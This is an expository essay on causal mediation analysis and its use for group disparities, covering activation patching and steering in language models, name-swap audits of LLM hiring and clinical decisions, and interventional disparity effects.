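# Mediation Analysis When the Exposure Cannot Be Set, and Its Use on AI Systems

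## Background: group gaps, mediators and the inside of a language model

Mediation analysis is a branch of causal statistics that estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third variable, the mediator. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of socioeconomic status, which can affect heart disease by shaping what people eat. Psychologists and epidemiologists developed most of the methods to study people, and researchers who study the insides of neural networks have since borrowed them. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces this development in a survey of the field.

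Some questions combine the two uses. Suppose, for example, that a language model gives harmful answers more often to one group of users than to another, and that some numbers inside the model vary with the group a user seems to belong to. How much would the gap shrink if someone changed those numbers?

Any question of this shape has four ingredients. The exposure, A, is the group attribute: A = 1 for users in the group that gets more harmful answers, A = 0 for the others. The outcome, Y, is whether an answer is harmful. The mediator, Z, is the internal representation that differs between the groups and that an engineer could change. The covariates, W, are measured characteristics within which to compare the groups, such as the topic of the user's question. Arrows show what is supposed to influence what:

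```
A → Z → Y        the path through the mediator
A → Y            every other path
W → A, Z, Y      background characteristics that may influence any of them
```

The arrows are assumptions. Schuler and colleagues stress that a statistical analysis generally cannot show whether a third variable is a mediator or plays some other role, so the researcher has to decide beforehand from knowledge of the subject.

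The total gap needs no such assumptions, because it only describes what happens:

```
total gap = E{ E[Y | A = 1, W] − E[Y | A = 0, W]  |  A = 1 }
```

E stands for an average. To get the total gap, we subtract the unexposed group's average outcome from the exposed group's at each value of the covariates. We then average these differences, weighting each covariate value by its share of the exposed group. If 6% of answers to exposed users are harmful, compared with 4% for comparable unexposed users, the total gap is two percentage points.

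### Potential outcomes and what can go wrong

Statisticians use potential outcomes to express what-if questions, such as how far the gap would shrink. Y(1) is the outcome a person would have if exposed, and Y(0) is the outcome the same person would have if unexposed. The effect of the exposure on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), but we can never observe both outcomes for the same person.

Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2020), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, illustrate this with eight invented high-school students, a college preparation programme and a readiness score from 0 to 10. Because the students are invented, the table can list both potential outcomes for each of them, and the programme raises the average score by 1.625 points. A real researcher would have only one score per student: 9, 8, 7 and 7 for the four who joined, and 3, 6, 9 and 4 for the four who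 did not. The two groups' averages differ by 2.25 points, which overstates the programme's average effect. Half a point of that difference would exist without the programme, because the joiners would have averaged 6 and the others 5.5. The remaining 1.75 points are the average effect on the joiners, who gained slightly more than the others would have.

Such head starts usually come from confounding. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and it makes them move together whether or not one affects the other. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of education, which influences which occupation people end up in and may also influence how happy they are. A raw comparison of happiness across occupations therefore mixes any effects of occupation and education. If the researcher has recorded education, comparing people with the same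 education removes the problem, and this is what the covariates are for. Confounding is unmeasured when nobody recorded the common cause, and researchers cannot tell from the data whether it is there.

Mediation makes this worse, because the mediator can have confounders of its own. *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (Pearl, 2014) uses the running example of a teaching programme that affects exam scores partly through homework. Assigning students to the programme by coin toss doesn't randomise who does the homework, and a motivated student may do more of it and also score better for other reasons. The same problem arises with the chatbot if one group of users asks more often about drugs or self-harm, because the topic may both shift the model's internal numbers and make a harmful answer more likely. An analysis that leaves topic out of W would then attribute the topic's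 effect to the representation.

Two further requirements get less attention. One is support, also called positivity, which means that the values being compared must occur in the groups concerned. To estimate outcomes for exposed people if they had unexposed people's mediator values, a researcher needs some exposed people with those values at every level of the covariates. Nguyen and colleagues' 2022 article works through a health programme in which the mediator is a score for effective use of medical care. If patients with poorly managed symptoms score no higher than 3 while comparable patients reach 5, the researcher has no data on how a 4 or 5 would affect the first group. Unlike confounding, support can be checked in the data, but Nguyen and colleagues complain that people seldom check it.

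The other requirement is a well-defined intervention, also called consistency. "Set Z to z" has to refer to one change, or to several changes with the same effect on the outcome. For example, a school can reduce bullying by supervising the playground or by moving the victim to another school. If these affect the victim's well-being differently, "the effect of less bullying" is undefined until we specify which one the school uses.

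Some exposures fail this requirement, whatever the mediator, because nobody can set them. Often the obstacle is practical or ethical. Pearce, Hope and colleagues (2025) note in *Causal mediation approaches for understanding pathways to inequalities and policy entry points* that researchers cannot randomise many of the policies that might reduce health inequalities. With race, the problem is also conceptual. No treatment changes a patient's race without changing the rest of their life, and it is unclear which childhood, neighbourhood or name the altered patient should have, so Y(0) may lack a definite meaning for someone in the exposed group (whether race can be a cause at all has long been disputed). A model's training history poses a similar problem, since training again on different data produces a different model. In all these cases, researchers can still measure the gap, and there may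 still be a mediator that someone can change.

### Natural and interventional indirect effects

To split an effect into a part through the mediator and a part around it, one needs a third potential outcome between Y(0) and Y(1). Write Z(0) and Z(1) for the mediator values a person would have when unexposed and exposed, and Y(1, Z(0)) for the outcome of a person who is exposed but whose mediator stays where it would have been without the exposure. The natural indirect effect is then

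```
NIE = E[Y(1, Z(1))] − E[Y(1, Z(0))]
```

In words, everyone is exposed, and each person's mediator moves from its own unexposed value to its own exposed value. One of the invented students, Bo, would score 4 without the college programme and 9 with it. The supposed mediator is self-awareness, which in Bo's case is low without the programme and high with it. Had Bo joined while self-awareness somehow stayed low, the score would have been 7. So 3 of Bo's 5 points come by other routes and 2 come through self-awareness. Over all eight students the averages are 0.5 and 1.125, which add up to the total of 1.625. (One can also hold the exposure at 0 while the mediator moves, and the answer may differ if exposure and mediator interact.)

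The arithmetic is easy only because the students are fictional. Bo's 7 assumes that Bo joined the programme but has the self-awareness Bo would have had without joining. The quantity is "cross-world" because it combines what happens to one person under two incompatible histories. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) illustrates the problem with a drug that causes headaches, so that patients on it take more aspirin, which may itself act on the disease. To isolate the drug's own effect in this sense, each treated patient would have to take exactly as much aspirin as they would have taken untreated. The experimenter can find out that amount only by leaving the patient untreated, and then can't observe the same patient treated. Randomisation and complete control over aspirin don't help, because the experimenter still doesn't know what dose to give.

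James Robins and Sander Greenland had pointed this out in 1992, when they introduced the idea as the "pure" direct effect. Pearl later renamed it "natural", according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015). Pearl says the objection put researchers off for nine years. Interest in the natural effect revived because of a set of assumptions under which ordinary data are enough to estimate it. The most demanding assumption is cross-world independence, which means that among people with the same covariates, the mediator value a person would have in one world does not help predict the outcome that person would have in the other. No experiment can test this directly, and it generally fails when the exposure affects another variable that influences both the mediator and the outcome. Pearce and colleagues give the example of low income harming a mother's mental health, which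 then affects both her child's self-control (the mediator) and the child's health. They say that almost every confounder of mediator and outcome in research on health inequalities is of this kind.

The interventional indirect effect avoids the cross-world value by giving up on the individual's own mediator. Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti, in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments*, proposed an early version in 2006. Let G(0|W) be a random draw from the mediator values that people with covariates W would have if unexposed, and G(1|W) the same for exposed. Then

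```
IIE = E[Y(1, G(1|W))] − E[Y(1, G(0|W))]
```

Everyone is exposed in both terms, and only the distribution of the mediator changes. If the eight students share the same covariates, their self-awareness levels without the programme form a pool of five lows, two mediums and one high. The natural effect assigns Bo his own level from that pool, which is low, while the interventional effect assigns him a level drawn at random from it. An experimenter who could set self-awareness could carry out the random draw, because they could learn the pool from a group that did not take part.

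The two effects coincide on average when no exposure-affected confounder of mediator and outcome exists, and generally differ when one does. The interventional effects also need not sum to the total effect, which some statisticians consider a defect. Nguyen and colleagues reply that the effects are meant to predict what an intervention would do, not to explain a total. That seems right as long as nobody reports one as "the share explained". Interventional effects are still well defined when confounders are unmeasured, but the estimates can be wrong. *How Much Chronic Disease Out-of-Pocket Expenditure Runs Through Pain?*, an analysis of Korean household data, uses interventional effects because cross-world independence was not credible there, and acknowledges that the data lacked disease severity and treatment intensity, two likely confounders.

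The interventional approach also suits group gaps because it doesn't require setting the exposure. Nguyen and colleagues consider sexual-minority adolescents, who report lower well-being and more bullying at school than their heterosexual peers. Their hypothetical intervention gives the minority students levels of bullying drawn at random from those of heterosexual students with the same covariates, and the effect is the resulting change in the well-being gap. Every student's identity stays as it is, so nobody has to imagine a gay student as a straight one. The interventional disparity indirect effect among the exposed, or IDIE among the exposed, is an effect of this type. It is the change in the exposed group's average outcome if its mediator followed the distribution found among comparable unexposed people. This assumes an ideal intervention that changes bullying and nothing else, which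 real anti-bullying programmes are unlikely to achieve.

### Activations, patching and steering

In a language model, the mediator is a piece of the computation. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a teaching tool for non-experts, describes that computation. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("Colosseum" is four tokens in one version of Meta's Llama). It turns each token into a long list of numbers. A series of layers then updates each list, using the lists at earlier positions in the text. The list at a given layer and position is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. To write more than one token, it adds the new token to the text and runs again. The model's weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, stay the same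 throughout.

An experimenter can use a whole layer's activation as the mediator, a single number within it (a "neuron"), or a direction. A direction is a weighted combination of many neurons, an axis in the space of possible activations along which some feature varies. Several directions together make a subspace. Mueller and colleagues describe the drawbacks of each choice. A whole layer carries many features at once, so changing it tends to affect more than the feature of interest. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Directions can match a human concept more closely, but there are infinitely many of them, and finding the right one requires additional methods that introduce their own errors. The problem of the well-defined intervention arises here too, because "change the model's representation of the user's race" could mean many different edits.

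Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another. Lincroft and colleagues' example takes three runs:

1. Run the source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and save the activations.
2. Run the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run the target prompt again, overwriting the activation at one layer and position with the saved one, and see whether the answer moves towards "Paris".

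If it does, that activation was enough to carry the difference in this context. Researchers usually repeat the third run across many layers and positions. Because a fixed network can be rerun, using an unexposed prompt as the source and an exposed prompt as the target gives Y(1, Z(0)) in the third run. This quantity is unobservable in people, and Pearl explains that even experiments on humans cannot supply it because nobody can rerun history.

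Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) emphasise in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that what the patch measures depends entirely on how the two prompts differ. Patching into the Colosseum prompt from the same sentence in Italian locates where the model keeps track of language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where it handles the landmark. The patch cannot detect anything the two prompts share. They also warn about backup components, which do little in normal runs but take over when an experimenter disrupts the main one. In one study they cite, the backups made up for about 70% of the loss, so the disrupted part looked less than a third as important as it was. Such backups matter a good deal when the aim is to measure how much of a gap runs through a component, rather than whether any of it does.

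Steering leaves the run's own activation in place and adds something to it:

```
new activation = old activation + α × v
```

Here v is a direction, called a steering vector, and α sets the strength, in the notation of *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026). *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a common way to compute v, which is to average the activations over each of two contrasting sets of examples and subtract one average from the other. The method relies on the observation that models represent many concepts, such as sentiment and the refusal of requests, as straight lines in activation space.

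Steering can change what a model does by setting the mediator to a value it would not naturally take. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this on two tasks, turning verbs into the past tense with Qwen and translating English into Spanish with Llama. They gave each model prompts with scrambled worked examples, then tried to restore the right answer by changing the model's activations. They compared each attempt with the gain from patching in activations from an unscrambled prompt at a chosen layer and every later one. Patching at the chosen layer alone achieved less than 2% of that gain, and steering by a natural amount did about as little. The steering vectors that worked recovered 54% and 82% of the gain, but they were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural difference between the two kinds of prompt.

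These are only two settings, which Shih and colleagues chose because steering worked well in them. But in another of their experiments, on models they had trained to write down each intermediate state of a puzzle, a small edit to the stored state made the next step follow the edited value 80% to 91% of the time, against about 2% for random edits of the same kind. So an edit sometimes does set the mediator in the sense the definitions require. An edit 77 times the natural size, however, is outside the support of both groups, and a fall in harmful answers after it would not show how much of the gap the representation mediated.

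## Swapping a name or pronoun: can group membership be set?

When researchers cannot set an exposure such as race or gender, they can change a signal of it instead. In a paired audit, they send out applications or prompts that are identical except for a name or pronoun, and compare the responses. Philosophers and statisticians have long disputed whether any difference should be called the effect of race or gender, and language models complicate the question further.

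The best-known audit is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). Between July 2001 and May 2002, they sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés to employers who had advertised in Boston and Chicago newspapers. Most employers received four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a distinctively African-American name, such as Lakisha Washington. They chose first names using Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not associate them with African-Americans, even though the names were distinctive in the birth records.

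Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with African-American names. An extra year of experience raised the chance of a callback by about 0.4 percentage points, so the 3.2-point gap equaled the effect of about eight more years of experience.

The exposure here is the race that a name suggests, the covariates are the rest of the résumé and the job, and the outcome is a callback. The obvious mediator is what the employer believes about the applicant, which nobody measured. The experimenters changed a line of text. Because they assigned names at random, confounding can't explain the gap in callbacks between the two sets of names. Support also holds, because any résumé in the pool could receive either kind of name.

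Whether the remaining requirement, a well-defined intervention, is met depends on what we take the intervention to be. "Replace Emily with Lakisha" is well defined, but "make the applicant Black" may not be. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge in a footnote that they measured only the effect of how racial a name sounds. They also worried that employers might infer social class from the names, so they compared each name's callback rate with the education of the mothers who chose it, and found little relationship.

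### Audits of language models

Researchers can run the same experiment on a language model cheaply and with far more pairs. Some audits use whole applications. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), a model rates 801 applicants for teaching jobs from 1 to 5, using their résumés and interview transcripts.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, kept closer to the original design. They took about 6,000 entry-level US job postings and wrote four pairs of candidates for each, for a total of 24,024. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, and differed only in first and last name. Fourteen models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, acted as a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone screen. Gao and colleagues turned off random sampling, as well as hidden reasoning in the newer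 OpenAI models.

Eight of the fourteen models appear below. A positive gap means more callbacks for White or male names, and an asterisk marks a gap whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The "yes" rates and the share of pairs with different answers come from the race audit.

| Model | Release | "Yes" rate | Pairs with different answers | White minus Black (points) | Male minus female (points) |
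|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 5.8% | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 25% | 9.5% | −0.35 | −5.80* |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | 48% | 3.8% | −0.61* | −1.85* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | 42% | 15.2% | −3.01* | −0.84* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Nov 2024 | 52% | 3.7% | −0.16 | −0.53* |
| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 13% | 11.7% | −0.16 | −0.68* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 78% | 7.4% | −0.14 | +0.11 |
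| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 65% | 5.9% | −1.60* | −0.67* |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names by 2.12 points, somewhat more than the 1.6 points Kline, Rose and Walters found among large US employers in a field experiment published in 2022. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points (two of these results are no longer significant after correcting for testing fourteen models), and four showed no clear gap. Ten of the twelve later models tested on gender favoured women.

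Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between model generations and suggest that changes in post-training, the stage at which developers shape a model's behaviour, caused it. The contrast with GPT-3.5-turbo is clear enough, but it is the only model representing the 2023 generation, and no two models in the audit differ only in post-training. They also report that the race and gender gaps are positively correlated across models, which would fit a common cause. However, the correlation depends on GPT-3.5-turbo and is about zero among the other twelve models with results for both gaps.

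Gaps are also hard to compare between models with very different acceptance rates. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of candidates, so a gap of 2.12 points means that it rejected those with Black names about a quarter more often than those with White names. GPT-oss-120b accepted 13% of candidates in the race audit and 45% in the gender audit, with the same prompt and postings, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

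A model can often change its answer when the name changes without favouring one group overall. GPT-oss-120b answered differently for the two candidates in 11.7% of pairs, twice as often as GPT-3.5-turbo. It favoured the White name in 1,382 of those pairs and the Black name in 1,421, so it has no clear racial gap.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, found a similar pattern in nearly a million summaries that four models wrote of résumés with different names. The facts in the summaries stayed largely stable, while the evaluative wording varied somewhat with the name, mostly at the extremes. When another model judged the summaries in a simulated hiring round, the outcomes were unstable in both directions, which an audit of average gaps could miss.

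### What the experimenter sets

The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that only something that could in principle be a treatment in an experiment can be a cause. He and Donald Rubin summarized this as "no causation without manipulation". On this view, none of these experiments measures an effect of race. But Holland accepts manipulations that nobody could carry out for physical or ethical reasons, as Greiner points out in *Causation and Manipulation*. For example, forcing people to smoke would be unethical, but we know what the experiment would look like.

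The argument for the rule is that a causal comparison needs groups that differ systematically in only one respect. In a drug trial, the placebo group shows what would have happened to the treated patients without the drug, because the drug is the only systematic difference between the groups. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* (Weinberger, 2021) considers the opposite extreme, in which a person could belong to another group only by differing in every other property too. It would then arguably make no sense to ask what the group itself contributed. Race may not be so extreme, but changing it would also change much of a person's life. *Causation and Race* (Holland, 2003) still finds a use for race in causal research, proposing to study how it interacts with things that people can manipulate. For instance, researchers could test whether a training course helps one racial group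 more than another.

Rubin later found a way to study discrimination while keeping the motto. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, define the treatment as the employer's perception of the applicant's race, rather than the race itself. A researcher can change that perception by changing the name on the résumé.

This also determines which variables count as covariates. In *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner dates the treatment to the moment when the decision maker first perceives the trait. The applicant's education is already in the past by then, so the researcher can hold it fixed. If the treatment were race itself, it would begin at birth, and education would be one of its consequences, so comparing applicants with equal education would remove part of the effect. The effect Greiner defines is narrower because it leaves out anything that discrimination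 did to the applicant's schooling.

Weinberger objects that the employer's perception of race can't simply replace race in a model of hiring, because that perception at the time of hiring does not explain why the applicant has few qualifications. The replacement also raises questions that never need answering in an audit, such as how many people sat on the hiring committee and when each of them noticed the name.

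Judea Pearl and the philosopher Clark Glymour reject the motto. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) summarizes this side's view that practical and ethical obstacles to changing something have no bearing on whether it is a cause. The Moon causes tides, even though nobody can move it. *Non-Manipulable Causes* (Lewis, 2026) explains that Pearl defines the effects of such causes with the "do-operator", which requires no physical intervention. Each variable in a causal model has an equation that determines it from its causes. To compute the effect of race, we replace the equation for race with a chosen value and use the remaining equations to calculate the outcome.

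Including race in a causal diagram helps in studying discrimination. Pearl's 2001 article on direct and indirect effects describes a hiring model in which race affects the decision both directly and through qualifications. The direct path represents discrimination by the employer. A diagram without race can't separate the two paths, and a complaint that an employer rejected an applicant because of race seems to depend on separating them.

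The difficulty with this answer is that race can be set in too many ways. Weinberger lists changing a person's appearance, changing how others see them, and changing whether they live in a society with racial disparities. These changes would have different effects, and "do(race = White)" does not specify which one we mean.

Such an effect would be hard to estimate from ordinary data in any case. Benmarhnia, Hajat and Kaufman (2021), in *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research*, examine the standard assumptions for race as an exposure. The common causes of race and health are diffuse historical and political processes that no dataset records. Segregation has also made some combinations of race and wealth so rare that regressions compare groups with almost no one in them, which is a failure of support. They also describe an interpretation,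 due to VanderWeele and Robinson, that does not require setting race. It concerns how much of a health gap would remain if, say, Black residents breathed air as clean as comparable White residents do. The next section covers this approach.

Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann have a different objection, which also applies to perceived race. Drawing on critical race theory and social psychology, they argue that people perceive a name together with the rest of the file, whereas an audit treats the two as separate pieces of information. Their example is a prosecutor who reads that an arrested man has no previous arrests. If the prosecutor believes that Black men face a higher risk of arrest, a clean record is surprising for a Black man and unremarkable for a White one, so the prosecutor learns different things from the same words. Adding more shared detail doesn't solve this. If both men were arrested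 in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the prosecutor may expect to find the Black man there and wonder why the White man was.

One result from the résumé experiment fits this account. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate by 2.29 percentage points for White names but by only 0.51 points for African-American names. Employers may have interpreted the same credentials differently depending on the name, or some may have stopped reading after the name.

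A milder view, that of Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a ‘Bundle of Sticks’*, treats race as a collection of elements, some of which experimenters can change. Weinberger replies that a name on a résumé is not an element of race at all. It is a signal of race, and the experimenter sets it to what it would plausibly have been if the applicant had been of another race:

```
race → name → callback
```

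Changing the name then tests whether race affects callbacks along this path, although the applicant's race never changes. Weinberger defends the idea with an example that Kohler-Hausmann used against such tests in 2018. In an imaginary society, Royals wear purple capes, and everyone else steps off the pavement for them. Kohler-Hausmann argued that people make way for a Royal, not for a cape, so an experiment with capes would miss why they step aside. Weinberger agrees that the experiment wouldn't explain the hierarchy, but argues that putting a cape on a commoner is still a good way to find out whether people treat the two groups differently.

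Weinberger seems right about detection. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't reject audits or dispute the conclusions that people have drawn from many of them. They want researchers to state what they think a perception of race includes and what equal treatment would require. Weinberger concedes part of this, because choosing a fair signal requires knowledge of a society. Sending a man and a woman to an interview in the same dress would be a poor test of sex discrimination, since only the man would be breaking a convention.

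Some of the dispute doesn't arise for a language model, because the fictitious applicant has no childhood to rewrite and the experimenter controls every word the model receives. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection applies almost literally. When the name comes first, the activations for a degree or a previous job depend on it, so swapping the name also changes what the model computes from the rest of the text, even though that text is the same.

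### Compound edits and the paraphrase baseline

A further problem is worse for language models than for employers, because models often change their answers when someone rewords a prompt without changing its meaning. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes every swap as a compound treatment. Replacing "he" with "she" changes the patient's gender, along with particular words and their statistical associations. Other ways of expressing the same change, such as adding a line that gives the patient's gender, may have different effects. If they do, "the effect of gender" has no single value, just as "the effect of less bullying" had none.

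Yang and colleagues propose comparing each swap with a harmless edit of the same size. They measure the proportion of tokens that the swap changes, then have another model paraphrase the original while changing about the same proportion. In one case, a patient's arms hurt after sneezing. The gender swap altered one token, so the paraphrase did too, turning a "somewhat" intense ache into a "fairly" intense one. For each prompt they then compute

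```
excess change = d(original, gender-swapped) − d(original, paraphrased)
```

where d is the distance between the model's answer probabilities for the two versions. If the average excess is no greater than chance would produce, the reaction to the swap is indistinguishable from a reaction to rewording.

They first tried this on 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, after removing those in which gender was clinically relevant. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers from a model with 8 billion weights. Paraphrasing changed 14.1%, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.27). Without the paraphrasing figure, the effect of the swaps would look like strong evidence of gender bias. The result did not hold for the other model they tested, which has 70 billion weights. Swaps changed 7.4% of its answers and paraphrases 6.0%, a small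 difference that chance would produce less often (p = 0.04).

Yang and colleagues then returned to MedPerturb, a 2025 benchmark whose creators had concluded that gender and writing style affected language models' treatment decisions more than clinicians' decisions. It has 100 patient descriptions, each with three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient can manage at home, should visit a clinic, or needs resources such as laboratory tests. Yang and colleagues applied four kinds of edit: swapping gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "maybe", and adding expressive language such as exclamations. With three questions, two Llama models and five measures of change, this made 120 tests. None of the 60 tests of gender edits stayed significant against the paraphrase baseline. Five of the other 60 did, all involving expressive language and the smaller model.

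Matching the paraphrases to the size of the edit mattered. On the question about managing at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens altered 6% of the smaller model's answers, while those that changed 60% altered 14%. For gender edits, 98% of the paraphrases came within half a percentage point of the target. The expressive edits were often too long to match, so their paraphrases tended to change fewer tokens than the edits did, which may have slightly inflated the five significant results.

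A null result here doesn't rule out a gender effect. With 100 patients, the tests could miss modest effects, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some paraphrases may change the meaning slightly, which would make a gender effect harder to detect. They did check that the method can find an obvious effect. When they swapped gender and asked the models whether the patient was male, the answers changed in 87% and 96% of cases.

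Comparing swaps with paraphrases can also reveal a subtle effect, as Yang and colleagues showed with Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies. Two Qwen models classified each of 4,472 people as a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gender in a biography changed the answer only about 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But the changes had a consistent direction. Making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which multiplies the odds by roughly 0.6. This shift was highly significant against both the paraphrases and a second baseline, which added an irrelevant sentence to the start of the biography. It rarely changed the final answer because the models usually strongly favored one answer already.

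As the biographies show, the MedQA percentages can't rule out bias, because a flip rate counts changes regardless of their direction. Suppose a paraphrase changes 140 of 1,000 triage decisions, 70 towards more urgent care and 70 towards less, and making the patient female also changes 140, 110 of them towards less urgent care. The flip rates are equal, but the paraphrase barely changes the average urgency, while the swap disadvantages women. Detecting such bias requires measuring the signed difference, as Gao and colleagues did with callbacks and Yang and colleagues did with the biographies.

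Two other reanalyses by Yang and colleagues weaken earlier findings of bias. Q-Pain is a set of 50 cases about prescribing pain medication, on which an older model, GPT-2 Large, had appeared to disadvantage Asian men. Yang and colleagues found significant differences in 5 of 28 comparisons between demographic groups, and in four of those five, paraphrasing also had a significant effect. This doesn't show that the effects are equal, but they also found no effect beyond the paraphrase baseline when they directly tested its direction by comparing Black and Asian men with White men. On DiscrimEval, a benchmark of high-stakes decisions, changing the person's race, gender or age shifted the log-odds of a decision by as much as 1, but none of the 14 demographic contrasts was distinguishable from the effect of paraphrasing.

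The choice of baseline also affects how to read more recent audits. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, tested ten models on descriptions of children in emergency departments. They added one phrase at a time, for example that the family had no insurance or needed an interpreter, and told the model to ignore such information. The urgency rating changed in 16% of cases for one Qwen model and in 5% for a version they had trained further on triage. They attribute these changes to the content of the phrase, but the baseline description has no added phrase, so some of the 16% may be a reaction to any extra text. Many of the phrases come in contrasting pairs, which allows a partial remedy. Comparing "uninsured" with "commercially insured" would cancel out the effect of having an extra line.

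### What a swap identifies

A paired audit identifies the average effect of replacing some wordings with others:

```
audit gap = E[ Y(W, s₁) − Y(W, s₀) ]
```

Here W is the rest of the application or prompt, and s₁ and s₀ are the two wordings, such as names from two lists. In the résumé audit of fourteen models, ordinary sensitivity to wording should push the answers in both directions and largely cancel over 24,024 pairs, so it probably doesn't explain GPT-3.5-turbo's 2.12 points. But Black and White names may also differ in how common they are, how many tokens they take up, and what class or generation they suggest, and averaging does not remove such differences.

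Gao and colleagues took some of their names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's discrimination experiment, and a model whose training data included discussions of that experiment might recognize "Lakisha" from it and respond accordingly. If so, part of the shift since 2023 would be specific to these names and might not extend to other Black applicants. The published confidence intervals don't account for this possibility, because Gao and colleagues computed them by resampling job postings, not names. Swapping names within each list would show how much the choice of name matters when the suggested race stays the same, and using a new list would show whether the gap also appears with other names.

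Even a perfect set of signals would leave out most of what group membership involves. The audit gap holds W fixed, but real applicants from different groups differ in W, partly because of earlier discrimination. Chatbot users from different groups may also ask about different things and write in different dialects, and many never state their race or gender. A model could therefore give identical answers when an experimenter swaps a pronoun and still give one group more harmful answers in everyday use.

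A swap also doesn't show what inside the model produces the difference. Researchers can investigate this by editing a race direction in the activations without changing the text, as a later section describes, but they then have to establish what the edit changes besides race.

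## Emergency calls and heart failure: shifting a mediator among the exposed

A paired audit changes a signal of group membership and holds everything else fixed. Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson, in their 2014 article *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions...*, instead suggested leaving group membership alone and changing a circumstance that differs between the groups. Epidemiologists often regress a health outcome on race while adjusting for socioeconomic status, but if nobody can set race, it is unclear what the remaining coefficient for race means. VanderWeele and Robinson showed when it can be read as the gap that would remain if socioeconomic status had the same distribution in both racial groups.

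In *Nonparametric estimation of the interventional disparity indirect effect among the exposed*, Rytgaard, Møller and Gerds (2023) adapted this idea to policies that apply only to the disadvantaged group. They use two Danish examples. The first concerns callers to the emergency medical services. The exposure is the absence of chest pain (A = 1), the mediator is whether the service sends an ambulance, and the outcome is death within 30 days. Nobody can set whether a caller has chest pain, but the service can change its rules for sending ambulances. The second concerns patients with heart failure. The exposure is low income, the mediator is whether they start medication after the diagnosis, and the outcome is death within a year. In both, the covariates are characteristics such as age, sex and earlier illnesses.

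### The formula

Rytgaard and colleagues write the interventional disparity indirect effect (IDIE) among the exposed as

```
Ψ = E[ Σz E(Y | A, Z=z, W) · ( γ(z | A=0, W) − γ(z | A, W) )  |  A = 1 ]
```

The term γ(z | A=0, W) is the proportion of unexposed people with covariates W whose mediator equals z. In the first example, with z = 1, it is the share of callers with chest pain, of a given age, sex and medical history, who get an ambulance. The second γ is the corresponding share among the exposed, because the condition A = 1 at the end of the formula applies to everything inside the brackets. The difference between the two shares is the size of the shift.

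E(Y | A, Z=z, W) is the average outcome of exposed people with mediator value z and covariates W. The formula uses the mediator distribution of unexposed people but not their outcomes. The sum runs over the mediator values, and the outer E averages the result over the covariates of the exposed group.

With a mediator that is either 0 or 1, a rise in the share with Z = 1 is an equal fall in the share with Z = 0, so the formula reduces to a product:

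```
Ψ = average over the exposed of
    (risk if treated − risk if untreated) × (rise in the treatment rate)
```

An invented example with round numbers shows how this works. Let W = 1 mark patients who have a second serious illness.

| | W = 1 | W = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the exposed group | 70% | 30% |
| Share of everyone | 40% | 60% |
| Risk of death, untreated | 30% | 10% |
| Risk of death, treated | 10% | 5% |
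| Treatment rate among the exposed | 30% | 50% |
| Treatment rate among the unexposed | 60% | 70% |
| Change in the exposed group's risk | −20 × 0.3 = −6 points | −5 × 0.2 = −1 point |

Weighting the last row by the exposed group's covariates gives 0.7 × (−6) + 0.3 × (−1) = −4.5 percentage points. The exposed group's risk of death would fall from about 19% to about 14.5%.

The shift doesn't give the two groups the same overall treatment rate. It would raise the rate among the exposed from 36% to 63%, but the rate among the unexposed must already be above 66%, because fewer than 40% of them have the second illness and patients without it are treated more often. The formula removes only the difference between exposed and unexposed patients with the same covariates, and leaves any difference associated with the illness itself.

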